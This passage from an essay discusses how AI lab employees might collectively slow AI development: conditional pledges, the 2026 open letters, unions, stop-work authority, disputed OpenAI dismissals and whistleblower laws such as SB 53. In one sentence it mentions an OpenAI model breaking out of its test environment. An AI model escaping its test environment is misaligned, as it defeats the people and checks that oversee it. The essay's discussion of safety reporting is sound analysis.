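A conditional pledge can get a stalled group to act, because nobody has to act before the others have promised to. Suppose the 100 employees in the second example could each sign a promise to object once three people had signed. The person with a threshold of 0 and the two people with a threshold of 2 would all be willing to sign, since each would be objecting alongside two others. After those three objected, the person with a threshold of 3 would join them, and eventually so would everyone else.

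*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, the May 2026 proposal, would use such a pledge to stop work on more capable AI. Each signer would promise to stop that work for at least K months if at least N employees of each leading company signed. The author left both numbers open. Signers could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show the number of signers at each company without naming the companies, and would publish signers' names only if the pledge took effect.

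The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. But AI researchers would be stopping work that is central to some of the world's most valuable companies.

The author's list of companies includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring N signatures at each would assure signers that no competitor could carry on unaffected, but it would also let the most reluctant workforce block the pledge. If each of the seven companies had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven doing so would be only 21%. Without the two Chinese companies, it would be 33%. The author asked whether a version without Chinese researchers would still be worthwhile.

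Signers could lose their jobs as well as several months' pay. Foreign staff on the H-1B, a common American work visa, would have 60 days to find another sponsor if they were dismissed. Researchers in China could attract the government's attention. The author also knew of no way to check that signers worked where they claimed without some risk that their employers would find out. A leak would expose the early signers before enough others had signed to protect them.

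One reader replied that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The reader also estimated that less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part. The author thought that companies still needed their researchers, but accepted that it might soon be too late for a walkout to have much effect. The threat of a walkout will weaken if companies automate more of their research.

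Unlike a shared tripwire, the proposed pledge depends on how many people sign, not on what the company does. Staff could combine the two: "If the company releases a major model with less than six weeks of outside testing, and 50 of us have signed, we will all refuse to work on the next one." This would make it easier to act, but the group would still need someone to decide whether a disputed case counted.

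### What the 2026 letters asked for

AI staff signed two large joint letters in 2026, but neither committed the signers to any action of their own. The first, "We Will Not Be Divided", concerned the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits on military AI. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed it (Fortune, 2026). They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

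The signers understood the problem Granovetter described. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* quotes their view that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand." But they didn't say what they would do if their leaders gave in, so when Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon in April, an employee who had signed the letter could stay without breaking any promise.

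In July, staff at several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief in the industry that no company can risk slowing down alone, and the request fits that belief.

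*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that 1,224 people had signed the letter by the day after publication. One estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, put signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. These figures are weak evidence of how many people would take a personal risk. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their staff could sign without defying their employers.

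Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, criticized the signers for playing down the danger. He objected to their describing a good future as "not guaranteed" when experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilization is a few percent or over 90%. thezvi would also have liked stronger language, but thought the mild wording was why so many influential people could sign. In the threshold model, a milder request lowers everyone's threshold, so more people sign, but each signature is weaker evidence of what the person would do if acting required a personal sacrifice.

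### Would a union help?

A union could bargain for some of the protections that a pledge lacks, such as a strike fund, severance pay and a rule against dismissal without good cause. Staff at Google DeepMind in London began a union drive over military contracts in May 2026.

American law would limit what a union could achieve. Employers have to bargain over pay, hours and other conditions of employment, which probably don't include whether to release a model. Supervisors have no protected right to unionize, and some research team leads would count as supervisors. In a strike over pay or conditions, an employer can hire permanent replacements. A union could therefore do more to reduce what staff lose by acting on their ethical limits than to change a release decision directly. For example, it could negotiate a rule that anyone dismissed for refusing a task on safety grounds keeps their unvested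 shares.

### Authority to stop and someone else to tell

Employers can make it easier for staff to object, even if staff haven't organized. They can grant stop-work authority, which lets a worker halt a dangerous task without first persuading a manager. US Department of Energy rules give this right to contractors' employees at its sites, including nuclear laboratories, when they discover a serious hazard. An AI developer could let whoever is monitoring a training run shut it down. That authority might have shortened the delay that David Robinson described at OpenAI.

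Stop-work authority mainly helps people act on hazards they have already noticed. Even then, they may hesitate if stopping would cost millions of dollars and the alarm might be false. The authority would help little if managers punished people for honest mistakes.

Employers can also give staff a way to raise concerns without going through the managers responsible for the schedule. During the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha wanted pictures of the wing to check for damage, but managers decided not to request them. Rocha drafted an email reminding colleagues of safety posters that read "If it's not safe, say so." He never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle recommended a separate engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

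Such independence later helped objections at NASA reach the person making the decision, which Rocha's email had not done. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them out and overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right.

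Aviation offers a model for reporting smaller problems. Since 1976 American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a confidential system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received well over a million reports, though nobody knows exactly how many accidents it has prevented. A similar system for AI developers could help staff notice that a shortcut their company called a "one-off" was common across the industry.

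AI developers have published more about reporting concerns than about stopping work. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, and Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to protect staff who report breaches of it. Neither company seems to have published a rule that would let an ordinary researcher block a release. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of leading developers, six of them anonymous, asked companies for a "culture of open criticism" and an end to agreements that forbid criticism about risk, as The Hill reported.

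A reporting line also depends on the people who receive the reports staying in their roles. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in August 2026, having already dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Other teams may have taken over the work, but an employee who had planned to report a concern to the preparedness team would have had to find someone else to report it to.

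### The disputed dismissals at OpenAI

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that early in 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned product and raising concerns about child safety. The product was AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, and that her departure had nothing to do with her objections. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

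The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni that autumn concerned their handling of information. OpenAI told Korbak that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure that AI systems can be monitored. The researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

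OpenAI said its investigation had found clear policy violations, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. A company can have good reasons to withhold them, including the privacy of the people it dismissed.

Critics found the timing of the firings suspicious. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, pointed out that OpenAI fired the three researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. But a company can sincerely want outside evaluation and still punish staff who share more than it has authorized. Whether the three researchers did that is disputed, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. An independent investigator could compare their messages with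 the policies in force at the time, and check whether OpenAI had fired people for similar breaches unrelated to safety.

The dismissals could discourage other staff even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know which message got Korbak dismissed may stop asking outside testers ordinary questions, such as how long they had with a model. That would make a breach harder to notice as well as harder to report.

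### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly help at the last stage of the chain, by making it less risky to report a problem. They can't make anyone notice a breach, and they can complicate the judgement, because an employee has to decide both whether a concern crosses a personal limit and whether it meets a legal definition.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law written for staff at leading AI developers. It protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

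The reported danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. For example, a product engineer who found an alarming test result might not qualify, because assessing such risks isn't part of the job.

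The European Union's general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If someone reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, so a researcher employed in San Francisco would probably gain little from it.

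The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A separate House draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section against retaliation. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

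Grassley's bill would cover warnings about any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresees that a model might break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did, and warns the government. It is unclear whether current law would protect that person. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out contracted evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI law. The defense amendment would at least include contractors.

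Someone who won a case under the bill could get their job back and receive double back pay, according to Congress.wiki. For a researcher with a hypothetical salary of $400,000 who had been out of work for a year, double back pay would be $800,000, counting only salary. The researcher in the earlier example had $2 million in unvested shares, so getting the job back could be worth more than the back pay.

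The table compares these laws with two older ones that also protect some refusals.

| Law | Whom it protects | What a report can concern | Does it protect refusing a task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | A violation of law | Yes, if the task would break the law |
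| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | A breach of the AI Act or certain other EU laws | No |
| Grassley's bill (not in force) | AI staff | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law | No |
| US nuclear safety law | Employees in the nuclear industry | A violation of nuclear safety law | Yes, if the task is illegal and they have told the employer why |

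None of the AI laws clearly covers what Korbak describes. METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI's management, so SB 53 might not protect a conversation with METR's staff even if Korbak's account is entirely true.

The refusal column matters for anyone whose tripwire commits them to refuse. Shortening a safety test is usually legal, so an employee who refused to help would normally have no protection. SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer's framework commits it to six weeks of outside testing, cutting that to four could break the law. An employee could then report the breach, and California's general law might protect them if they refused to take part. The developer can still amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

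None of these laws would compensate employees for the shares they give up by resigning. An employee who plans to resign if a tripwire is crossed may therefore do better to send a protected report first, after talking to a lawyer. If the company fires them for the report, they may have a legal claim that they would not have had if they had resigned.
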